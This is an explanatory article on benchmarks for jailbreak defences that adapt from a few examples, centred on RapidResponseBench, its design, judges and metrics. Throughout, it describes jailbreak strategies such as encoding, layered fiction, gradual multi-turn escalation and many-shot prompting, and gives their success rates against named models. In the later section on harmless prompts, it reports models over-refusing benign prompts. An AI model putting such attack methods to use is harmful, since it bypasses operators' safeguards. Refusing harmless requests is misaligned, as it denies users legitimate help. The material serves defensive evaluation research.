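# Benchmarks for jailbreak defences that learn from a few examples

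## Why defenders have to learn from a few examples

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to give help its safety training or filters should block. Benchmarks for few-shot jailbreak defence measure how well the people who run a model can repair it after a new jailbreak appears. A defender sees one or a few examples of the jailbreak, changes the system, and then faces attacks that were not among the examples. The repaired system should stop most of those attacks and still answer ordinary users. RapidResponseBench, which Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rapid Response*, works this way.

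One example can teach a defender something about the next attack because a single attack strategy can produce any number of jailbreak prompts. An attack strategy is a general way of building jailbreaks, such as role play or encoding. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes this as a function. The attacker starts from a harmful request $P$ that the model would refuse and applies a transformation $T$ to get the jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P)$. The attack succeeds if a judge, the model or person that decides whether an answer is harmful, finds that the answer provides what $P$ asked for. The judge compares the answer with $P$ and ignores $P_j$, since $T$ may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A defender who has just found a new jailbreak has one or two examples of $T(P)$, often without knowing $T$, and wants to block $T(P)$ for every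 other harmful $P$.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

Operators rarely rely on the model alone. In their survey, Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act, beginning with safety training, in which developers adjust the model's weights until it refuses harmful requests. Training adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but every model needs its own training run. Operators can also repeat the safety rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. They can rewrite it in minutes, but how well it works depends on the model. In the survey's tests, a safety reminder in the system prompt cut one attack's successes by 78% against Llama-3-8B but by only 15% against Mistral-7B, another small open model.

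A guard is a classifier, separate from the model, that checks a prompt or an answer and decides whether to block it. An input guard checks the user's prompt before the model processes it, which adds little delay and lets the operator stream the answer word by word. An output guard can detect harmful content in the answer itself, but the operator must hold text back until the guard has checked it. Some systems also influence which words the model chooses during generation.

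Each layer has its own weakness. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in an earlier survey also titled *SoK*, describe two faults in safety training that hand-written jailbreaks exploit: refusal can conflict with something else the model has learned to do, such as following instructions, and a request can look unlike anything in the safety data. A system prompt is only text in the model's context, so a user's text can weaken its effect. An input guard is often much smaller than the model it protects, so it may miss a disguised request that the larger model can interpret. If the guard reads one message at a time, it will also miss harm that an attacker spreads over a long conversation. Disguising the question is less effective against an output guard, but the attacker can try to make the model disguise its answer too.

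Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak against a model with a guard as successful only if the guard allows the prompt or the answer and the judge still finds the answer harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer past all the defences. If a guard lets 20% of attacks through and the model gives harmful help on a tenth of those, the ASR is 2%. The tester has to measure that tenth on the attacks that passed the guard, because a disguise that gets past the guard may also work unusually well on the model.

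### Why a good score on known attacks says little about the next one

If a defender builds these layers once and never updates them, their score on a collection of published jailbreaks measures only how well they stop those attacks, and the next attacker may use a different one.

In a survey from September 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues ran nine attacks, each on the same 50 harmful requests, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average. The model gave harmful help on only 2.5% of the harmful prompts in a separate test set without these attacks, so it usually refused harmful requests that weren't disguised. The researchers then added defences one at a time. The table shows results for four of the nine attacks and two of the defences. One defence puts sample refusals in the model's prompt, and the other repeatedly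 deletes parts of the user's prompt and checks what remains.

| Attack, by kind | No added defence | Sample refusals | Delete and re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (Cipher) | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated search for readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 76% | 66% | 46% |
| Layered fiction (DeepInception) | 42% | 16% | 32% |
| Request recast as code (CodeChameleon) | 62% | 46% | 18% |

A tester who used only encoding attacks would have judged both defences perfect, but they often fail on the other attacks. Which defence does better changes between fiction and code, so even their ranking depends on which attacks the tester used. The samples are small, but the gaps between rows are far larger than the fall from 76% to 66%, which is five requests at two percentage points each.

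Larger models are similarly uneven. Xu and colleagues tried 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. An automated search for effective wording succeeded 95% of the time against the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never against o1-mini. Yet an attack that hides the request inside an everyday writing or coding task still succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% against o1-mini. Newer models were not always more resistant overall. The attacks had an average success rate of 62% against Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, which was slightly higher than against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither survey tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so their figures are better evidence of this unevenness than of how often jailbreaks work today.

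Attackers who study a particular defence do even better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found rates near zero.

Researchers working on image classifiers faced both parts of this problem earlier. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers harder against one kind of image distortion. The robustness score for that distortion rose from 72 to 89, but the average score for six kinds kept out of training fell from 42 to 37.5. In *MetaAdvDet*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) treated the detection of new adversarial images (images altered to fool a classifier) as a few-shot problem, by their account for the first time. They measured detection with the F1 score, which accounts for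 both missed and false detections. Given five examples of an unfamiliar attack on one of their datasets, their detector scored 0.79 and an ordinary network scored 0.64.

### Preventing every jailbreak or repairing after each one

Peng and colleagues doubt that researchers will soon find a system that resists every jailbreak. They point out that outsiders have broken strong defences within hours of release, and that a decade of similar research on images made little headway. They instead propose rapid response, in which the operator watches for new jailbreaks and, on finding one, changes the system quickly enough to block the whole family of related jailbreaks before many people use it.

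The plan depends on the operator noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume an operator can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, but not while sending it. A thorough check may cost too much to run on every answer, need a human reader, or take longer than a user will wait. Reports from outsiders also help, especially if the operator runs a bug bounty, which pays people for disclosing flaws.

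A serious objection to rapid response, which Peng and colleagues raise themselves, is that the first attacks succeed. If a single answer can do great harm, a later repair comes too late, and only the defences already in place could have helped. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges with a jailbroken model, since the operator can cut it off partway. It also works better if people tend to try a new jailbreak on minor requests before anyone uses it for dangerous ones. So rapid response and existing defences mostly complement each other. Safety training and guards determine how often a new jailbreak gets through, and a fast repair limits how long it keeps working.

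Defenders also have few examples because they need to respond quickly. In these benchmarks, an observed example is a successful jailbreak that the defender sees before adapting. Unless the operator's own testers produced it, somebody received a harmful answer, so a defender who waits for fifty such examples allows fifty harmful answers. A bug report may contain only one prompt, and the defender may not have the program or recipe needed to generate more. Ma and colleagues described the same problem for images, where most detectors needed tens of thousands of training examples and new attacks appeared too quickly for anyone to collect that many.

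### Three things that "few-shot" can mean

In machine learning, a "shot" is one labelled example of a class, and few-shot learning means learning from a few of them. Jailbreak researchers use "few-shot learning", or a similar phrase, for three different things.

The benchmarks measure few-shot adaptation, in which a defender changes a system after seeing a few attacks. The defender can use any method, such as retraining a guard model, writing a filtering rule or editing an instruction.

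In few-shot prompting, the user or operator puts worked examples in the prompt, and the model follows their pattern with no change to its weights. A defender can use this to adapt to new attacks. In one of the defences that Peng and colleagues tested, the guard's prompt contains the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming message. But few-shot prompting doesn't always involve adaptation. The sample refusals in the table above are also examples in a prompt, and they stay the same whatever attack appears next.

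Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same tendency to follow a pattern by filling the model's context with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

All three can occur in one experiment. For example, a defender might observe a single many-shot jailbreak, store it, and place it in a guard's prompt as an example. This counts as one shot in the benchmark because the defender observed one attack, however many examples that attack contained.

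### The same example, two different repairs

A protocol is the whole procedure that turns observed examples into a changed system. It includes generating any extra data, training or prompting, and setting the threshold at which a guard blocks. Two defenders with different protocols can start from the same model and the same example and end up with systems that behave differently.

In a hypothetical case, a bookshop runs a chatbot whose one rule is never to reveal how a crime novel ends. A customer gets it to reveal an ending by asking for the ending as a crossword. The shop has only this conversation to learn from, and two engineers each write a protocol.

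Anna has a language model write two hundred crossword requests for the endings of other novels. She trains a guard to tell them from ordinary customer questions, none of which happens to involve a crossword. Ben has the model ask for endings in many forms, including quizzes, letters and verse, and he adds harmless crosswords to the questions that the guard should let through. Both then set the threshold so that the guard blocks 1% of a sample of ordinary questions. The results might look like this:

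| New request | What the shop wants | Anna's guard | Ben's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending of another novel, as a crossword | Block | Blocks | Blocks |
| The ending of a novel, as a limerick | Block | Allows | Blocks |
| A crossword about garden birds | Allow | Blocks | Allows |
| Whether a novel is too sad for a holiday | Allow | Allows | Blocks |

Anna's guard has learned to recognise crosswords, while Ben's has learned to recognise questions about how books turn out. Ben's guard therefore catches the limerick, but also a customer who only wants some advice. Neither engineer made a mistake in the training. The single example didn't show which of its features mattered, so what each guard learned depended on the data its protocol added. The threshold matters as well. If Ben raised the score needed to block a request, the holiday reader might get an answer, but so might the person with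 the limerick.

Anna and Ben would both get a perfect score on a test containing only new crossword requests for endings. Their scores would differ only on the other three rows, which someone has to choose to include in the test.

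## Building the test: what the defence sees and what it is tested on

Choosing what goes into the test is harder for a real benchmark than for the bookshop. The builder must decide which attacks the defender sees, which to hold back for the test, and who judges the answers. RapidResponseBench is a good example because Peng and colleagues released its attacks, defences and scoring code with the paper in November 2024.

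### Six strategies and three sets of attacks

Peng and colleagues began with six attack strategies, which they implemented with the public toolkit EasyJailbreak. All six are black-box attacks, meaning the attacker only sends prompts and reads answers and doesn't need the model's weights. The researchers also made a variant of each strategy to imitate an attacker who alters a jailbreak once the original stops working.

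| Strategy | Kind of attack | What the variant changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewords the request until a version works | Also disguises individual words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task and disguises some words | Uses a different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to relax its rules | Adds another instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Many-shot | Fills the context with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
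| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a code | Uses a different code |

Peng and colleagues drew three random, non-overlapping groups of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list of such requests. They ran the six original strategies on the first group to produce the attacks that a defender may observe. They ran the same strategies on the second group for the in-distribution test, and the six variants on the third group for the out-of-distribution test. Each set therefore comes from 600 attempts.

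If the groups overlapped, a guard could do well by remembering the requests in the observed attacks, without learning anything about the attack methods. Separate groups make this harder, though they don't rule it out. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) warn in *JailbreakBench*, an earlier benchmark for attacks and defences, that many lists of harmful requests contain duplicates. Two requests that differ by a few words can end up in different groups, so a careful builder would compare requests by meaning before splitting the list.

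The defender gets between one and 25 successful examples of each of the six strategies. A "one-shot" result on this benchmark therefore uses six examples in total, and a 25-shot result uses 150.

Peng and colleagues ran all this against GPT-4o and two small open models (Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), each protected by the same input guard, Llama Guard 2. The published many-shot attack never got past the guard, so they changed it until it did. The changed version still never worked on GPT-4o, so they dropped it for that model. If a strategy always fails, the defender has nothing to observe or repair, so which strategies are usable depends on the system under test.

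For harmless prompts, the benchmark uses WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, filtered to remove inappropriate content. The benign refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the repaired system refuses or blocks. The defences also learn from WildChat prompts, so the harmless test prompts resemble the harmless training prompts. Peng and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before. Some of its good performance on harmless prompts after a repair may therefore come from adapting to this particular collection.

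### What the defender is allowed to know

The benchmark depends on Peng and colleagues' assumption that operators recognise harmful answers only after sending them. If the defender could run the judge on every answer before the user saw it, the best defence would be to block any answer the judge flagged, and nobody would need to learn from examples.

The assumption also favours the defender by supplying only real jailbreaks. A live operator would receive some mistaken reports too, such as a complaint about an answer that was merely rude. A defender can tolerate one bad example among 25, but if it is the only example, the whole repair might be built around a harmless conversation.

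The defender also sees examples of all six strategies together, without labels saying which strategy each belongs to, and makes a single repair for all of them. This seems realistic for an operator with a pile of unsorted reports, but it complicates the out-of-distribution test, because at least two of the six variants combine things the defender has already seen separately. The PAIR variant disguises words in the same ways as the original ReNeLLM, and the Crescendo variant encodes its messages, as Cipher does. A guard that blocks these variants may have combined what it learned from two strategies, which is useful, but a guard that had seen only PAIR might not have blocked the PAIR variant.

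A builder could separate the two effects with extra runs. In each run, the defender would see examples of only one strategy, repair the system, and be tested on that strategy's variant. If the guard blocks the PAIR variant after seeing only PAIR, it has generalised from PAIR. If it blocks the variant only after seeing all six strategies, the examples of the other strategies helped.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar attack

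In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" describes data that differ from the training data in some important way. The difference can be small or large, so out-of-distribution scores from two benchmarks can measure different things. In RapidResponseBench, the term refers to variants of a strategy that the defender has seen.

In the bookshop, another crossword asking for an ending would be an in-distribution test. A crossword with its clues in French would be an out-of-distribution test in Peng and colleagues' sense. The limerick would be an unseen-strategy test, because the defender had seen no limericks or other verse. RapidResponseBench has no test of that kind, but Kang and colleagues ran one for images, using the six kinds of distortion they had kept out of training.

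The existing tests are the right ones for measuring how well a repair holds against people who copy a jailbreak and adjust it. A defender who wants to know whether earlier repairs will help at all against jailbreaks based on a new idea needs the missing test.

### Leaving one strategy out

The benchmark's own materials are enough to build an unseen-strategy test. The tester picks one of the six strategies, such as Cipher, and removes all its examples from what the defender sees. The defender repairs the original system using examples of the other five strategies, and the tester then tests the repaired system on Cipher attacks. The tester does this for each of the six strategies, starting from the original system each time.

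Once the observed examples of a strategy are removed, the defender must use only the five remaining strategies to choose the guard's threshold and training settings. If the protocol uses a language model to write more attacks, those must also come only from the five. A defender who tries ten settings and keeps the one that works best on Cipher is still learning from Cipher, even if its examples have been removed.

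For each strategy $s$ the tester needs three attack success rates.

| Score | System under attack | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $b_s$ | The original system, before any repair | How exposed the system was to $s$ at the start |
| $u_s$ | Repaired using the other five strategies | How often $s$ works while it is still new to the defender |
| $f_s$ | Repaired using all six strategies | How often $s$ still works once the defender has seen it |

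The difference $b_s - u_s$ measures how much the defender improved against $s$ by learning about other attacks, and $u_s - f_s$ measures the further improvement from seeing an example of $s$. They sum to the total improvement, $b_s - f_s$, which RapidResponseBench already measures.

Suppose that Cipher attacks succeed 40% of the time on the original system. With one protocol, the rate falls to 30% after repairs against the other five strategies and to 2% once the defender has also seen Cipher. With another protocol, it falls to 8% and then to 4%. The usual in-distribution test would favour the first protocol, 2% against 4%. But 28 of its 38 points of improvement came only after somebody had found a Cipher attack and reported it. Until then, users of the second system would have been much safer. (These numbers are invented, and nothing in RapidResponseBench shows which pattern is more common.)

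The score $u_s$ can also be higher than $b_s$, which would mean that repairing the system against five strategies had made it more vulnerable to the sixth. This could happen to a guard without anyone noticing. If the operator keeps the share of blocked harmless prompts fixed, a guard that blocks more prompts matching the five patterns may block fewer prompts of other kinds.

In every run, the tester should also measure performance on the five observed strategies, because $u_s$ doesn't measure transfer if the protocol failed to learn even those. The tester should measure the benign refusal rate too, because a guard that blocks nearly everything will score very well against attacks it has never seen.

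The tester should also publish all six values of $u_s$. An average of 20% could mean 20% on every strategy, or 4% on five of them and 100% on the sixth, in which case an attacker would use the sixth. Six strategies are also a small sample of the attacks that people might invent, a problem discussed under the comparison of protocols. Testing this way adds a moderate amount of work, because each protocol needs seven repairs instead of one for every number of examples and every model in the test.

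The harder problem is deciding what counts as a different strategy. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by how the attacker searches for a prompt that works and by the "carrier", the form in which the finished prompt packages the harmful request. PAIR and ReNeLLM search differently but share a class of carrier, the contextual wrapper, which embeds the request in a story, role or task. An input guard receives only the finished prompt, so PAIR's prompts may be fairly similar to the examples a guard was trained on if those came from ReNeLLM. Leaving only PAIR out of training would then make for a rather easy test. A stricter design would treat all attacks that share a carrier as one strategy and leave out both.

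### Where new attacks come from

The six strategies in RapidResponseBench date from 2023 and 2024, and attackers have developed new ones since. Once a builder freezes a list of attacks, the scores leave out every later attack until somebody turns it into working code. Fang and colleagues call this a coverage gap. Usually an engineer has to read the paper, guess at the details it leaves out, and check that the code behaves like the original attack.

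Jailbreak Foundry automates this with language models in three roles. A planner reads the paper and writes a specification, a coder turns the specification into a program, and an auditor compares the program with the specification line by line and sends back corrections. After a limited number of rounds, the system runs the attack with the original paper's target model, requests and judge where possible. If the success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published figure, the system tries once more to fix the program.

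Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks this way, at an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt success rates differed from the published ones by only 0.26 percentage points on average, but that is because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. For five attacks that the team rebuilt both with and without the original code, the average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% from the paper's text alone, compared with the 77% that the papers had reported.

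In a few-shot benchmark, it does little harm if a reimplemented attack's success rate is a few percentage points too low, as long as every defence faces the same version. Losing the attack's central idea would be worse, because the defence would then learn from and be tested on a different attack. Fang and colleagues checked four attacks by hand and found that all four kept the central idea. That is encouraging, but the benchmark's builder would still have to check the other 26.

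A builder can't simply use all 30 rebuilt attacks, because an attack that never works supplies no observed examples, as with many-shot on GPT-4o. Against GPT-5.1, six of the attacks never worked, and the most successful worked 94% of the time. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, half never worked, though one succeeded 82% of the time. A builder who wants to compare several models has to choose between a short list of attacks that work on all of them and a different list for each.

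With a larger collection, the builder can hold back whole classes of carrier. Fang and colleagues sort their 30 attacks into five such classes. Eleven attacks use contextual wrappers, eleven obscure the request so that the model has to reconstruct it, three use formal structures such as code, three only rephrase the request, and two mix several methods. Holding back all eleven obscured attacks would be a much more demanding test than holding back Cipher alone. However, Fang and colleagues haven't yet added defences to their system, so the builder would have to supply those. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a toolkit with 29 defences and 19 attacks, which might save some of the work.

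Sometimes the attack strategies in a benchmark are still useful but the prompts are out of date, because developers have trained on them or because they no longer work on newer models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to renew the prompts. The method runs existing attacks for 200 harmful requests on four small open models to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts, then keeps the 500 that work on the most models. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against models that had played no part in the selection, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same pool.

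To make a fresh test, the builder runs the process again. Zhang and colleagues did this, excluding every prompt from the first version, and compared how the two versions ranked ten models. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.822, which means that four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Scores from the two versions should therefore be broadly comparable, though two models with close scores might swap places.

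The 500 most successful prompts covered only 77.5% of the original requests, since some requests had no prompt that worked widely enough. When Zhang and colleagues included every request, the average success rate fell to 73.3% with one selection method and 80.3% with another. A few-shot benchmark should probably cover every request, and it would also need to record which strategy produced each prompt so that the builder could separate the observed strategies from the unseen ones.

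Rerunning the process with the same attacks produces new prompts that use old strategies, which renews an in-distribution test. An unseen-strategy test also needs new strategies, so the builder has to add attacks to the process, perhaps from Jailbreak Foundry. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a supplement to red-teaming (having people or programs attack a system to find its faults). They don't measure how often the tested models refuse harmless prompts.

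### Keeping a new attack new

Even if a tester withholds an attack from the defender, the defender's models may already have been trained on it, a problem researchers call contamination. Most defenders start with a guard model that somebody else trained, and many use a language model to write extra training data. If the developers of either model trained it on a published attack, that attack isn't really new when the test begins.

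If a model has already been trained on the attack being tested, the effect on the results depends on which model it is. A guard trained on the attack will block much of it before any repair. Both $b_s$ and $u_s$ will be low, and the tester may credit the defender's protocol with protection that came from the guard's original training. If the data-writing model was trained on the attack, the repair will look better than it would against a new one, because the model can use its training to write variations that nobody could have inferred from the one example it was shown.

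RapidResponseBench is open to both problems. The papers on PAIR and ReNeLLM appeared in October and November 2023, while Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3.1-70B, the model that writes the extra attacks, are from 2024. Both models therefore came out late enough to have trained on the two strategies, though this doesn't prove that either did. Publishing a benchmark can also cause contamination. Chao and colleagues released their collection of jailbreak prompts partly in the hope that developers would train on them. Afterwards, the success rate of one attack against OpenAI's models dropped to about 5%, which they attribute to safety patches.

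The simplest precaution is to use attacks that appeared after the models. Fang and colleagues list their 30 attacks by date, from October 2023 to December 2025, and 18 of them are from 2025. All 18 are newer than Llama Guard 2, but none is newer than a guard released in 2026, so the list needs constant additions. The builder should check the carrier as well as the date, because a paper from December 2025 may describe a new way of obscuring a request that a guard can recognise from its training on older ciphers.

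Another option is to commission attacks and keep them private until the test is over. They stay private while the tester controls the models, but sending them to a commercial model gives its developer a copy, so each attack may be good for only one round of testing.

Whichever method the builder uses, the original system's score $b_s$ is worth publishing next to the repaired one. If a supposedly new attack fails against the original system, it might be contaminated or just weak, and either way testers can learn little about the repair from it. To check whether the data-writing model relies on prior knowledge of the attack, a tester could run the same protocol with a current model and with a similar one released before the attack. If only the newer model produces a good repair, prior knowledge is one possible reason, but the newer model might also write better data in general.

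### Which judge to use

Every score so far depends on a judge. RapidResponseBench uses Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, with judging instructions written by Chao and colleagues. They chose this model after comparing six candidates on 300 examples. Of these, 200 were jailbreak prompts with the responses to them, labelled by three experts, and 100 were harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones.

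Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 both matched the experts' judgements more than 90% of the time. Llama Guard 2 matched them 87.7% of the time, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark 78.3%, and a set of simple rules 56%. Chao and colleagues preferred Llama-3-70B to GPT-4 because anyone can download it, while OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time. They also valued Llama-3-70B's low rate of false alarms, even though it might miss some successful attacks.

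That was a sensible choice in 2024, but the evidence behind it covers little of what the judge has to do in RapidResponseBench. All 200 jailbreaks in the comparison came from three kinds of attack, and PAIR was the only one that RapidResponseBench also uses. The comparison included no long Crescendo-style conversations and no ciphers, which can lead a model to answer in code.

Newer work gives more reason for caution. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that are flagged. A judge's reported attack success rate is the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. About 45% of the answers were harmful according to the human labels, so we can calculate the rate each judge would have reported for the same answers.

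| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a larger or better-instructed judge might do much better. Still, a tester who used Qwen2.5-3B would conclude that almost no attacks succeeded.

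A judge's error rate can differ from one model to another, so its errors can change how defences rank, and the builder can't simply correct the totals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for more than 6,000 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four specialised judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's answers to undisguised requests and on 58% of another's. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

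These results look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. They also didn't test Llama-3-70B. The results therefore don't show that RapidResponseBench's scores are wrong, but they make it hard to assume that one judge is equally good on six strategies and their variants.

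Repeated attempts make false alarms more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attack counts as successful if any of 100 attempts is flagged. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, even if the model never gives harmful help. Schwinn and colleagues found that false alarms inflate success rates in practice. In one of their comparisons, an attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once they corrected for false alarms.

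A judge's false alarms also make it harder to tell a good repair from an excellent one. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If half of all attacks succeed before a repair, the measured success rate is 46%. If the repair makes the model refuse or deflect nearly all of them, so that only 0.5% succeed, the measured rate is about 2.4%. The real rate has fallen a hundredfold, but the measured rate has fallen only about nineteenfold. This affects input guards less, because a blocked prompt produces no answer to misjudge. A benchmark that compares guards with defences that change the model could therefore favour the guards for a reason unrelated to safety.

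The builder can reduce these errors by choosing requests whose answers are easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues found that keeping only the 41 most consistent of their 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But this narrows the test, because it tends to exclude harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda.

It also helps to follow Chao and colleagues, who don't let anyone submitting an attack or defence use the benchmark's judge, in case they fit their method to its mistakes. A few-shot benchmark has an extra reason for this rule, because the judge's verdicts on which attacks succeeded may also determine which ones the defender sees. If the judge wrongly counts a certain kind of harmless answer as a successful jailbreak, the defender learns to block the prompts behind it and then earns credit for blocking more of them in the test.

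Gao recommends that researchers report the judge's precision and recall on a sample that people have labelled. In a few-shot benchmark, that sample should include answers from every strategy, before and after the repair. Checking the repaired system's failures takes little work, since a person has only twelve answers to read if 2% of 600 attacks appear to succeed. Finding the harmful answers that the judge missed takes longer, because they could be anywhere among the attacks that got past the guard, so the builder must also read a random sample of those.

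## Choosing what to measure beyond refusal

Even a perfect judge can only identify which attacks succeeded. A defender also needs to know whether the repair works against altered attacks, how many examples it took, and how much worse it makes the model for ordinary users, so a benchmark needs several measures. In the table, $b$ and $f$ are the ASR before and after the repair. In the formula for forgetting, $a_{k,t}$ is the ASR of attack $k$ after repair $t$.

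| Measure | Formula | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | successful attacks ÷ attempts | Attacks still work |
| Reduction factor | $b / f$ | The repair changes little |
| Out-of-distribution gap | $f_{\text{out}} - f_{\text{in}}$ | The repair stops copies of a jailbreak but not variants |
| Learning curve | $f(n)$ after $n$ observed examples | The defender needs many examples |
| Benign refusal rate | refusals ÷ ordinary harmless prompts | The system turns away ordinary users |
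| Near-miss refusal rate | refusals ÷ near-miss benign prompts | The system reacts to appearances |
| Capability loss | test score before − test score after | The repair damages the model |
| Forgetting | $a_{k,t} - a_{k,k}$ | A later repair undoes an earlier one |
| Added delay | response time with the defence − time without it | Users wait longer |

### How far the attack success rate falls

After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best protocol that Peng and colleagues tested cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the in-distribution test and by 93.6% on the out-of-distribution test. These are reductions by factors of $1/(1-0.996) = 250$ and about 16, respectively. An attacker who alters the jailbreak therefore keeps 6.4% of the original success rate, compared with 0.4% for one who copies it.

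The factor is easier to compare than the percentage, but it becomes unstable near zero. If 300 of 600 attacks succeed before a repair and one succeeds after it, the factor is 300. One more success after the repair would halve it to 150. The factor also doesn't show the starting rate, since falls from 40% to 4% and from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold. A tester should therefore publish both rates and the counts used to calculate them.

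The gap between the out-of-distribution and in-distribution rates shows whether the defender has learned more than the form of the examples. In RapidResponseBench, a filter made of text-matching rules was among the best defences against new attacks of the same form, but its performance dropped much more on the variants than a retrained guard's did. A small gap isn't good in itself, because a useless defence fails equally on both tests. The variants may also have been weaker from the start, so the tester should compare the fraction $f/b$ that survives on each test as well as the gap.

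The learning curve shows how many examples a protocol needs. Suppose two protocols both bring the ASR down to 1% after 25 examples, but one gets there after the first example and the other is still at 20% after ten. The two would look the same in a benchmark that reports only the 25-example result. Peng and colleagues instead repeat the test with different numbers of examples. Both the retrained guard and the text-matching filter cut the in-distribution ASR more than fifteenfold after one example of each strategy.

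### The cost to ordinary users

A system that refuses every prompt is useless, but only its benign refusal rate, 100%, shows this. It scores perfectly on the first four measures in the table, with an ASR of zero, no gap between the two tests, and a learning curve that starts at zero and stays there.

When attacks are rare, a defence with even a small error rate can block far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A guard with a false-positive rate of 1% (the share of harmless prompts that it blocks) wrongly blocks about 10,000 prompts. Even if it catches all 100 attacks, only about 1% of the prompts it blocks are attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

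A balanced test hides this problem. On 600 attacks and 600 harmless prompts, the same guard would make 600 correct blocks and about six wrong ones. The test also needs many harmless prompts to measure low rates. With only 1,000, a guard that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts will block about one, and a guard that wrongly blocks 0.01% will usually block none.

An average refusal rate for harmless prompts can also hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on harmless and harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a collection about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. One of the models refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

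Refusals are fairly easy to count. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, the benign refusal rates the judges assigned to the models were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), while the rates of harmful help had a correlation of only 0.36. A tester can therefore trust a small difference in benign refusals more than an equally small difference in ASR.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

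Ordinary prompts are an easy test for a guard because few of them resemble attacks. A harder test uses harmless prompts that do resemble attacks. A standard example is asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Researchers call the tendency to refuse such prompts over-refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training that makes a model reject more harmful prompts may also make it reject more of the harmless ones that resemble them.

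Over-refusal remains common in some recent models. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept spoken questions, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless questions that sounded harmful and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. These questions were meant to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The rates also changed with the system prompt, and telling a model to examine requests more carefully sometimes made it refuse less often. A defender who repairs a system by editing its instructions has to measure how the edit changes refusals of harmless prompts, since they could rise or fall.

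Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful help. The model Airavata refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's near-miss prompts, yet gave harmful help on 11.7% of harmful prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. A high refusal rate is therefore not evidence of safety. A defender who tightens a guard still risks blocking more harmless prompts. The correlation compares models that different developers trained in different ways, whereas lowering one guard's threshold can only make it block more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

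The choice of near-miss prompts can change which of two models refuses more often. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 40.7% of prompts and Teuken-7B refused 4.6%. On XSTest, another collection of near-miss prompts, Airavata refused 1.6% and Teuken-7B refused 11.1%.

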